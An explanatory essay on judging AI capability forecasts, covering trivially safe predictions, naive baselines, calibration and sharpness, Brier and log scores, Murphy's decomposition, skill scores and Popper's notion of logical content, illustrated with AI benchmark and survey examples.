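# What makes an AI capability forecast informative rather than trivially safe

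## What a safe forecast is, and how forecasts are scored

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Companies, survey panels, prediction markets and individual researchers publish such forecasts, and more of them fall due every year. They are hard to judge because a forecast can come true when its author committed to very little or simply extended an obvious trend. That kind of success shows little about how well the author understands AI. Meteorologists faced the same problem decades ago, and most of the tools for grading forecasts come from them.

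### One question and four answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that people use to compare AI models. Once the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, its results no longer show which are more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore merges many benchmarks into one scale without a ceiling, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

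In Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, people bet play money on the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. Suppose four people had forecast that score just after GPT-5 came out.

- "AI will keep improving." The top score will be above 150.
- "No change." The top score will be 150.
- "The trend continues." A straight line through the two reference models climbs 20 points in about 14 months. Extended to the end of 2026, it reaches roughly 174.
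- "Progress will slow to less than half its pace." The top score will be about 160.

By late October 2026, most of these forecasts had been resolved. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a score of 166 to Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with two other models sharing the top spot. The forecasts of "no change" and 160 had failed, the trend forecast of 174 was still open, and "AI will keep improving" had come true.

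A forecast is trivially safe if it comes true under almost any course of events that people take seriously. "AI will keep improving" is trivially safe when the question concerns the highest score on record, which can't fall unless the scale is revised. The forecast fails only if nobody releases a better model for more than sixteen months. In early 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 1.8% chance that the final score would be below 155. The forecast would be correct whether the final score was 151 or 250, so it doesn't help a company choosing how much computing power to buy, or a ministry wondering whether its exams will still work at the end of the year, since both would plan very differently for those two scores.

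The person who said 160 took a risk and was wrong, but the forecast was still informative because it excluded most possible outcomes, including the one suggested by the past rate of progress.

### Baselines, base rates and trends

"No change" and "the trend continues" are both naive baselines, meaning forecasts that follow a mechanical rule. Weather forecasters call "no change" persistence. The default trend is the path a measure would follow if its recent rate of change continued, which gives 174 in the example. For yes-or-no events, the usual naive baseline is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen, ignoring the details of the particular case. If it rains on three days in ten in some town, the base-rate forecast for any day there is 30%.

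A naive baseline becomes a null model when people treat it as the hypothesis a forecaster must beat to earn credit. For example, asking whether the forecast of 160 did better than the default trend's 174 uses that trend as a null model.

Much of the argument about AI forecasts concerns one measure, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the models a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes. The doubling time is how long a growing measure takes to double. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology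 Review, gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months.

Safe and risky forecasts of the 80% time horizon look much the same. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so anyone who had forecast only that "the time horizon will grow" was right within three weeks. The median expert forecast of 3.4 hours implied a sharp slowdown, although it sounds like a cautious extension of the trend. If the 80% horizon also doubles every four months, 1.5 hours in late April becomes about six hours by the end of December. One has to calculate whether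 a forecast departs from the trend, because its tone is a poor guide.

### Calibration and sharpness

Careful forecasters usually attach probabilities to their predictions, and the calibration and sharpness of those probabilities matter. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it proves right. A 95% forecast for a yes/no event is sharper than a 60% forecast, and a forecast that the index score will be between 170 and 175 is sharper than one of between 150 and 200.

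Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed by simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster can easily be calibrated without knowing much. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome scattered around it. An ideal forecaster knew the current state and centred the forecast on it. A base-rate forecaster ignored the current state and issued the same forecast every round, with twice the variance. The standard check, a histogram that comes out flat when forecasts and outcomes agree, could not distinguish the two, and two other forecasters with built-in biases also passed. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring, among calibrated forecasters, the one who gives the narrowest range.

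### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Two rules are the most common. In both, *n* is the number of questions, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Log score = (1/*n*) × Σ log₂(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. It ranges from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. The log score is 0 at best and has no lower limit. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and giving 50% to what happened scores −1 bit.

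The first rule comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. His version also counted the error on "no", so its yes/no scores are twice the modern ones. In his example of ten actual rain forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecasts scored about 0.1 on the modern scale. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

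At the end of 2024, AI Digest opened a survey on what would happen in AI during 2025, which 421 people eventually answered. Some of the questions concerned the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the median probabilities that a rating would rise: 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.1225, and their mean is a Brier score of about 0.26. Someone who had answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. The log score is also slightly worse than that of a 50% forecast, at −1.03 bits against −1. Three questions are far too few to judge anybody on, but they show how one confident miss can outweigh two decent forecasts.

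The Brier score and the log score differ sharply when an event that forecasters considered nearly impossible happens. Suppose one person gives 1% to an event, another gives 0.01%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores on that question are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −6.6 and −13.3 bits. Some of the AI outcomes that matter most are ones that many people had all but dismissed, so the choice of rule can decide which forecaster scores better overall.

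### Why the score should reward honesty

Brier worried about forecasters who study the scoring system instead of the weather. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write this as S(Q,Q) ≥ S(P,Q), where S(P,Q) is the expected score of a forecaster who announces P but believes Q, and higher is better. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

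The Brier case takes two lines to check. A forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and wonders what probability *p* to state. With a chance of 0.7 the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *p*)². With a chance of 0.3 it does not, and the penalty is *p*². The expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The square on the right cannot be negative and is zero only at *p* = 0.7, so stating 70% is the best choice. The remaining 0.21 comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty and stays the same whatever probability they state.

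Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, compare the Brier and log scores with a linear score, which uses the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it. The table shows all three scores for the forecaster who believes the probability is 70%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score in bits (higher is better) | Expected linear score (lower is better) |
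|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.88 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Under the linear score, a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A tournament that used it would get many exaggerated forecasts, and nobody could tell afterwards which forecasters had been confident and which had exaggerated to score better.

### Why being right often is not yet a merit

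A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it does not make their scores comparable when they answered different questions. The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right and almost useless. The guide also contains an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which 83% were correct. Because 260 of the 365 days were dry, forecasting "no rain" every day would have been correct 71% of the time.

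Rare events also make probability scores look better than the forecaster's skill warrants. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always states 1% earns a Brier score of about 0.01, where lower is better, without examining any of the cases. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, scored 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, which was true about half the time. Forecasts that pooled seven climate models scored 0.19, against 0.25 for always stating 50%. The pooled forecasts drew on real knowledge of the climate, yet 0.19 looks far worse than the 0.01 earned by always stating 1%. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

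The AI Digest survey shows how badly a count of hits can mislead on AI. It covered five benchmarks, with these results in Epoch AI's account:

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
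| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Someone who answered "it will go up" to all five would have been right every time. The panel's median forecast never matched the outcome exactly, but it put the FrontierMath score at twenty times its starting value and missed by less than one point, which is more impressive. Any grading method that ranks "it will go up" above this panel measures the wrong thing. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by a group that helped to run the survey, calls the panel "about right" on benchmarks, which is fair.

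People disagree about what it should measure instead. Some say a forecast is informative if it scores better than a naive baseline on the same questions. Forecasters often express this advantage as a skill score, the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes. Philosophers of science have proposed valuing a forecast in proportion to how much it rules out, which is called its logical content. Others care most about whether the outcome would count for one theory of AI progress and against another. Some defend the person who said 174, because forecasting that a trend will continue is already a commitment when many people doubt the trend.

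All four views have practical problems. "The trend" depends on the starting date and measure used to draw it. Whether insight improves on simple rules is a factual question, and the record on AI is short. A system that rewards boldness may end up rewarding luck. Some of the boldest AI forecasts describe whole scenarios, and people disagree about how much credit a forecaster deserves when a scenario comes true late or only in part.

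## The view that a forecast must score better than a naive baseline

The view that a forecast is informative only so far as it improves on a naive baseline goes back to an argument about tornadoes.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued daily forecasts of whether conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools Finley's results into one table.

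| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have done better by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That rule would have been right 98.2% of the time without using a weather map.

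Finley's warnings were still informative, because tornadoes struck on 28 of the 100 occasions when he warned of one and on only 23 of the 2,703 when he didn't. Gilbert measured this by comparing Finley with chance. He reasoned that 100 warnings scattered at random would have coincided with about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes. He subtracted those chance hits from Finley's 28, and also from the 123 occasions that had a warning, a tornado or both. Dividing the first result by the second (26.2 by 121.2) gives 0.216, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gilbert attributed the excess over chance to "skill in inference", and meteorologists still use the word skill in this sense.

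The philosopher C. S. Peirce soon got 0.523 from the same table. He treated the forecasts as a mix of an infallible forecaster's and a random one's, and calculated the infallible forecaster's share. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a different method and got 0.142. All three found that Finley had beaten chance, but they disagreed widely about how much.

The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which advises the world's weather services, now distinguishes between accuracy and skill, which Finley had conflated. Accuracy is how closely forecasts agree with what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually random chance, "no change" or the base rate.

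### Why a baseline is a fair test

Anyone can look up how often something has happened or extend a line on a chart, so a forecaster who does no better than these naive baselines has given people nothing they couldn't easily have worked out themselves. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, suggests comparing a forecast with whatever forecast people would use if it were unavailable. For a company planning its purchases of computing power, that might be last year's rate of progress. The comparison then measures how much the forecaster adds to the plan.

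A forecaster's raw score depends on both their ability and how hard the period was to predict. A calm summer improves every weather forecaster's record, and a year in which AI benchmarks follow their trends improves the record of everyone who forecast steady progress. Comparing the score with a baseline's on the same questions removes much of this effect, because an easy year improves the baseline's score too.

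Organisers of forecasting tournaments have built the idea into their rules. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a running contest in which AI systems and people forecast the same future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, which already publish a crowd's probability. If an entrant leaves one of these blank, the organisers fill in the crowd's figure. They acknowledge this may look generous, but they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage by scraping the market websites. An entrant can therefore get the crowd's score on those questions without any work, and has to improve on it to show any ability.

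### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts: calibration error, resolution, and the uncertainty of the outcomes. Resolution measures how far the outcome rates for different forecasts differ from the overall base rate. To beat a forecast that always gives the base rate, a forecaster needs more resolution than calibration error.

A forecaster's *N* yes/no forecasts can be grouped by stated probability. Group *k* holds *n*ₖ forecasts of *P*ₖ, and the event happened in a share *f*ₖ of them. The base rate *b* is the share of all *N* questions in which the event happened.

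Within a group, a share *f*ₖ of the questions has a squared error of (1 − *P*ₖ)², and the rest have a squared error of *P*ₖ². Their average is

*f*ₖ(1 − *P*ₖ)² + (1 − *f*ₖ)*P*ₖ² = (*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)

This is the same algebra that showed why honesty pays under the Brier score, with *f*ₖ in place of 0.7. Averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its size, gives

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)*f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)

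The second sum measures how mixed the outcomes are inside the groups. It is 0 if every group contains only events that happened or only events that didn't. The overall mixture of outcomes, *b*(1 − *b*), equals the mixture inside the groups plus the spread between them:

*b*(1 − *b*) = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)*f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ) + Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *b*)²

To check this, multiply out the right-hand side and use the fact that the weighted average of the *f*ₖ is *b*. Solving for the mixture inside the groups and substituting it into the Brier score gives Murphy's result:

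Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so 0 is the best value. Resolution is how far the event rates in the forecaster's groups differ from the overall base rate, and higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the score of someone who states the base rate every time. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate exactly when resolution is larger than the reliability penalty.

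Suppose that 100 yes/no questions resolve, 60 of them yes. Forecaster A says 60% every time. Forecaster B says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 resolve yes. Forecaster C divides the questions the same way as B but exaggerates, saying 95% and 15%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
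| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.0125 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.1625 |

B's resolution is 0.09 because each group's frequency, 90% or 30%, differs from the base rate of 60% by 0.3, and 0.3² is 0.09. C's probabilities are off by 0.05 in one group and 0.15 in the other, and the mean of the squared errors is 0.0125.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B knows much more. C is miscalibrated but still scores much better than A. Anyone who noticed C's habit could recover B's forecasts by reading 95% as 90% and 15% as 30%. Nobody can repair A's forecasts this way, because A never indicated which questions were more likely to resolve yes.

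Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that miscalibrated forecasts can be corrected in real time, not only in hindsight. Their method replaces each stated probability with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the forecaster stated that same probability. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration penalty, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster who separates likely events from unlikely ones but states the wrong probabilities is therefore still useful.

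### Calibration without knowledge

Forecasters often advertise their calibration. A good record is reassuring, but people can achieve one without knowing anything about the subject.

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), notes that a weather forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would be well calibrated. The forecaster doesn't need to know that frequency in advance. Dawid gives a rule for estimating it from the record of past rain, ignoring clouds, pressure and season. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, the forecaster states a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next day. If the share of rainy days settles down to any value, the forecasts settle down to the same value and become calibrated.

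Dawid's main theorem also makes a forecaster's own confidence poor evidence. It applies to people who forecast day by day, learn each outcome before the next forecast, and assign probabilities that obey the laws of probability. Such people must be certain that they will turn out to be calibrated, whatever their past record. Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster would be so sure.

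A forecaster can be calibrated even against an opponent who chooses the outcomes to prevent it. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so it rains on exactly the days when the forecaster called rain unlikely. If the forecaster chooses partly at random, Nature can't predict the forecast and so can't exploit it, and the stated probabilities come to match the frequencies on any sequence of weather. In some versions of the method, the forecaster only has to choose between neighbouring probabilities, with odds that depend on past errors.

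Foster and Hart illustrate the difference between calibration and real knowledge with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones, is miscalibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the calibrated 50%. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by Brier score and not by calibration alone. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) also opens by noting that calibration cannot separate true expertise from uninformative procedures.

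Knowledge improves the Brier score by helping a forecaster sort likely events from unlikely ones. In another of Foster and Hart's examples, rain nearly always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has spotted this knows that a first wet day is followed by a second 90% of the time, and a second by a dry day 90% of the time. Events with a 90% or 10% chance add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average Brier score, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. Someone who hasn't spotted the pattern can't reach 0.09 on those days by adjusting their probabilities.

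Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves a more general version. He calls one forecaster better informed than another if they could imitate the other's forecasts using only their own, randomizing where necessary. B could imitate A by replacing both 90% and 30% with 60%, but A couldn't imitate B without knowing which 50 questions deserve the higher figure. Bröcker shows that a better-informed forecaster always has at least as much resolution under the Brier score, the log score and every other strictly proper score. This is the best theoretical reason for using such scores to identify insight.

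### Resolution without insight

Resolution measures distance from the base rate, which is often very easy to beat. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with one ocean and two small islands, where nobody can forecast the weather beyond knowing each island's usual climate. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures on each island, along with forecasts drawn at random from that island's climate. When they pooled the islands and calculated skill at forecasting whether the temperature would be above zero, the random forecasts appeared skilful, and more so the more the islands' climates differed.

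Suppose the warm island's average temperature is one standard deviation above zero and the cold island's is one below. The temperature is then above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Someone who forecasts those two probabilities every day has a Brier score of 0.13. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster's error is 47% lower than the baseline's, without knowing anything about any particular day. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately.

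The same problem arises with trends in AI. Suppose each of the 100 questions was about whether the record score on some benchmark would pass a certain level by the end of the year. Half the levels were a little below where the current trend leads, and half were a little above. A spreadsheet that extended each trend and allowed for the usual scatter might give 90% to the lower levels and 30% to the higher ones, exactly as B did. B's resolution of 0.09 shows that B did more than quote the base rate, but B may only have been extending trends.

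The remedy is to compare the forecaster with the trend line. Siegert argues that the long-run frequency is often a poor reference when the data contain trends. He shows how much the choice of reference matters with forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, a period of clear warming. He measures error in kelvin with a score that extends the Brier score from yes/no events to quantities. The forecasts have an error of 0.138, against 0.215 for a reference that ignores the order of the years and 0.179 for one that starts from the previous summer. Switching to the second reference cuts the measured resolution of the same forecasts by nearly half, from 0.079 to 0.043.

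### Skill scores

A skill score turns such a comparison into a single number:

skill = 1 − *S*/*S*_ref

*S* is the forecaster's average error, or any other score for which 0 is perfect and higher is worse, and *S*_ref is the same score for the reference. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who matches the reference has 0%, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

Suppose a benchmark score stands at 40 after gaining 15 points in a year. A forecaster predicts that it will reach 60 in another year, and the prediction market forecast is 65. The score reaches 70, so the forecaster missed by 10 points.

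| Reference | Its forecast | Its error | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 30 | 67% |
| Trend | 55 | 15 | 33% |
| Crowd | 65 | 5 | −100% |

The forecaster looks excellent against "no change", fairly good against the trend and poor against the crowd. Using squared errors instead of absolute ones would raise the skill against "no change" to 89% and against the trend to 56%, so anyone reporting a skill figure also needs to say which error they used. For yes/no questions, the base rate is another common baseline.

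Unlike the other references, a crowd forecast may include contributions from people with real insight, but copying it takes none, so a published crowd forecast works as a naive baseline. In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries on questions taken from prediction markets. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none demonstrably beat it. Copying the ten-day-old price that the organisers had supplied would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

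Skill scores can swing widely on a single question. The forecast in the previous section was that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 160 by the end of 2026, when the trend pointed to 174. If the record ends the year at 166, the forecaster will have missed by 6 points and the trend by 8, for a skill of 25%. At 167 the two would tie, and at 173 the forecaster's skill would be −1,200%. If the trend were exactly right, the formula would require division by zero. Anyone using skill scores should therefore average the errors over many questions before dividing.

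Skill scores can also reward dishonesty. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that converting a proper score into a skill score often makes it improper. This happens when the reference is the base rate of the questions being tested. The denominator then depends on the outcomes, and a forecaster can gain slightly by stating something other than what they believe. The problem fades as the number of questions grows, and it disappears if the evaluator fixes the reference beforehand. Subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the baseline's also avoids it, because nothing the forecaster states can change the baseline's score.

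### Counting the gain in bits

The log score gives a cleaner way to measure an advantage over a baseline. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened and the baseline gave it *q*, the forecaster's gain is

gain = log₂(*p*/*q*) bits

Suppose the baseline gives an event a 20% chance and a forecaster says 60%. If the event happens, the forecaster gave it three times as much probability as the baseline did and gains log₂(3) = 1.58 bits. If it doesn't, the forecaster gave that outcome 40% where the baseline gave it 80%, and loses 1 bit.

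If events that this forecaster calls 60% likely do happen 60% of the time, the average gain is

0.6 × 1.58 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 bits per question

In general, the expected gain of a calibrated forecaster on a yes/no question is

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A calibrated forecaster therefore expects to score better than the baseline whenever the two disagree, and larger disagreements bring larger gains. But if events that a miscalibrated forecaster calls 60% likely happen less than about 39% of the time, the forecaster scores worse on average than a baseline of 20%, even when the true frequency is above 20% and the forecaster was right that the baseline was too low.

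Bröcker's general form of the decomposition connects this to Murphy's. Under the log score, resolution is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcome frequency in each of the forecaster's groups and the base rate. B gains about 0.30 bits per question over A's constant 60%, or about 30 bits over the 100 questions. B would gain nothing on any question over a trend line that gave the same 90% and 30%.

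The measure also gives little credit to trivially safe forecasts. Manifold's traders thought it 98.2% likely that the top index score for 2026 would be at least 155. Someone who declared it certain would gain log₂(1/0.982), or 0.03 bits, if it happened. Someone who gave 60% to an event with a baseline of 20% would gain about sixty times as much if that event happened. The measure needs no separate rule against safe forecasts, because the crowd's probabilities limit what anyone can gain from them.

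### The choice of questions

Critics can object that all these scores depend on who chose the questions. A forecaster might pick only topics they know, or an organiser might fill a tournament with questions that the trend already settles, leaving little room to beat it. Most of this can be addressed by having everyone answer the same questions and not letting entrants choose them. Karger and colleagues sample ForecastBench's questions automatically, in equal numbers from each source, and require every AI system to answer them all.

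A subtler problem is that the base rate depends on how questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, studied a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, with hundreds of questions on topics from elections to disease outbreaks. A base rate makes sense for rainy days but much less for a mixture of unrelated questions, where the wording determines whether "yes" means that a war starts or that peace holds.

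Rewording some of B's questions can cut B's skill against the base rate from 38% to 6% without changing what B knows. If the 50 questions on which B said 30% are reversed, so that "Will the score pass 80?" becomes "Will the score stay at 80 or below?", B says 70% on those, and 35 of the 50 resolve yes. B's Brier score is still 0.15. But 80 of the 100 questions now resolve yes, so always stating the base rate would score 0.16 instead of 0.24, and B's resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.01.

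Merkle and Hartman solve this by recalculating the decomposition under many labellings and averaging the results. A simpler solution is to use a reference that makes a separate forecast for each question. A trend line that gives 30% for the original question gives 70% for the reversed one and scores the same on both, so the forecaster's advantage over it doesn't depend on the wording.

### Small samples

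The components of the decomposition are also unreliable when there are few forecasts. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that small samples make forecasters look worse calibrated and events look less uncertain than they are, while resolution can be overestimated or underestimated. They propose a correction that reduces the bias and prove that no formula can remove it completely.

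A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% only three times can't be right 70% of the time, because the event must happen in none, one, two or all three of the cases. On average this forecaster gets a reliability penalty of 0.07, over five times C's penalty for exaggerating.

If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each group contains only one question, so its frequency is either 0 or 100%, and the formula gives perfect resolution even to random guesses. Analysts usually avoid this by rounding the forecasts into a few bins. The total Brier score doesn't have these problems, so comparing it with a baseline's total is safer than comparing the components.

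Even a comparison of total scores needs many questions to be reliable. Suppose that a trend line gives 70% to each of a series of events, a forecaster says 80%, and 80% is correct. The forecaster's Brier score is better than the trend's by 0.05 when an event happens and worse by 0.15 when it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.01 per question with a standard deviation of 0.08, so it takes 256 independent questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. The survey of AI progress for 2025 covered only five benchmarks, and questions about AI are seldom independent, since a single strong model can move the results of many at once. A few dozen questions can be enough to identify a forecaster who does much worse than a simple rule, but confirming a modest advantage may take many years.

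### The choice of reference

The meaning of a skill score also depends on its reference forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson argue that there is no single absolute benchmark for skill, because different unskilled forecasts get different scores. Someone with a Brier score of 0.28 on the 100 questions would beat a person picking probabilities at random, who would average 0.33, but would lose to A's constant 60%. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast.

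Finding the best naive baseline may take some work. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* compares the base rate and "no change" with the best weighted average of the two. The average is more accurate than either, so using it as the baseline lowers the skill scores of many kinds of weather forecast. For an AI benchmark, the corresponding baseline would be a weighted average of "no change" and the trend, which forecasts that progress will continue at a slower pace. A forecast of a modest slowdown might beat both simple rules and still do no better than their average.

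The same improvement can look trivial or impressive depending on the comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives an example from sport. A model that uses home advantage and each team's record of wins and losses does 0.8 percentage points better than one that uses only home advantage. A prediction market does another 0.4 points better than that. The market's gain is half as large as the gain from knowing which teams are playing and how good they are, although 0.4 points sounds negligible on its own. Reporting a forecaster's advantage beside the gap between two simple rules helps readers judge its size better than a single skill figure does.

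The comparison can also be too harsh. Bridgewater AIA Labs tested its AI forecasting system on questions from busy prediction markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the system did worse than the market, but that a combination of the two did better than the market alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the market price lacked.

A forecaster who scores worse than a naive baseline may still deserve credit if mixing the two forecasts improves on the baseline. This can happen whenever the two make different mistakes. If a trend line is 6 points too high and a forecaster is 8 points too low, the forecaster has the larger error, but the average of the two is only 1 point off. The evaluator must choose the mixture before the outcomes are known, because in hindsight some mixture will always do at least as well as the baseline, even if it is the one that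 gives the forecaster no weight.

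## The view that a forecast must rule much out

Comparing a forecast with a baseline works only if the forecast can be wrong. Many public predictions about AI can't be wrong, or could be wrong only in circumstances that nobody expects. In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper explained why statements like these are worth so little. He was writing about scientific theories, but much of his argument applies to forecasts too.

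### Content and improbability

Popper held that people learn from a statement only because it rules out some possible outcomes. Nobody learns anything from "It will rain on Friday or it won't", because it is true whatever happens. "It will rain on Friday" rules out a dry Friday, and "More than 20 mm of rain will fall on Friday" also rules out a drizzle. The more a statement rules out, the greater its logical content.

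A statement that rules out more can come true in fewer ways, so it is less probable. Popper turned this into a measure:

content of *a* = 1 − probability of *a*

A statement that is certain to be true has a content of 0. If there is a 30% chance of rain on Friday, a forecast of rain has a content of 0.7 and a forecast of no rain has a content of 0.3.

Adding a further claim never lowers the content. Popper's example joins "It will rain on Friday" (*a*) to "It will be fine on Saturday" (*b*). Both have to come true for the combined statement to be true, so

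probability of (*a* and *b*) ≤ probability of *a*

and therefore

content of (*a* and *b*) ≥ content of *a*

If a fine Saturday has a 50% chance whatever happens on Friday, the combined forecast has a 15% chance, and its content is 0.85. The content stays at 0.7 only if the extra claim adds no risk, as when someone forecasts a benchmark score above 80 and adds that it will be above 70. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* combines dozens of claims, so it has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, and its content is close to 1.

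Popper argued that scientists who want theories with a lot of content can't also want theories that are probably true, because content rises as probability falls. He thought scientists learn more from a bold conjecture that soon proves false than from a list of truisms. This goes too far for forecasts, because a scientist whose theory fails has learned where to look next, while a company that bought too much computing power on the strength of a bold forecast has mainly lost money. A forecast's content shows how much the forecaster committed to, but it gives no reason to believe the forecast.

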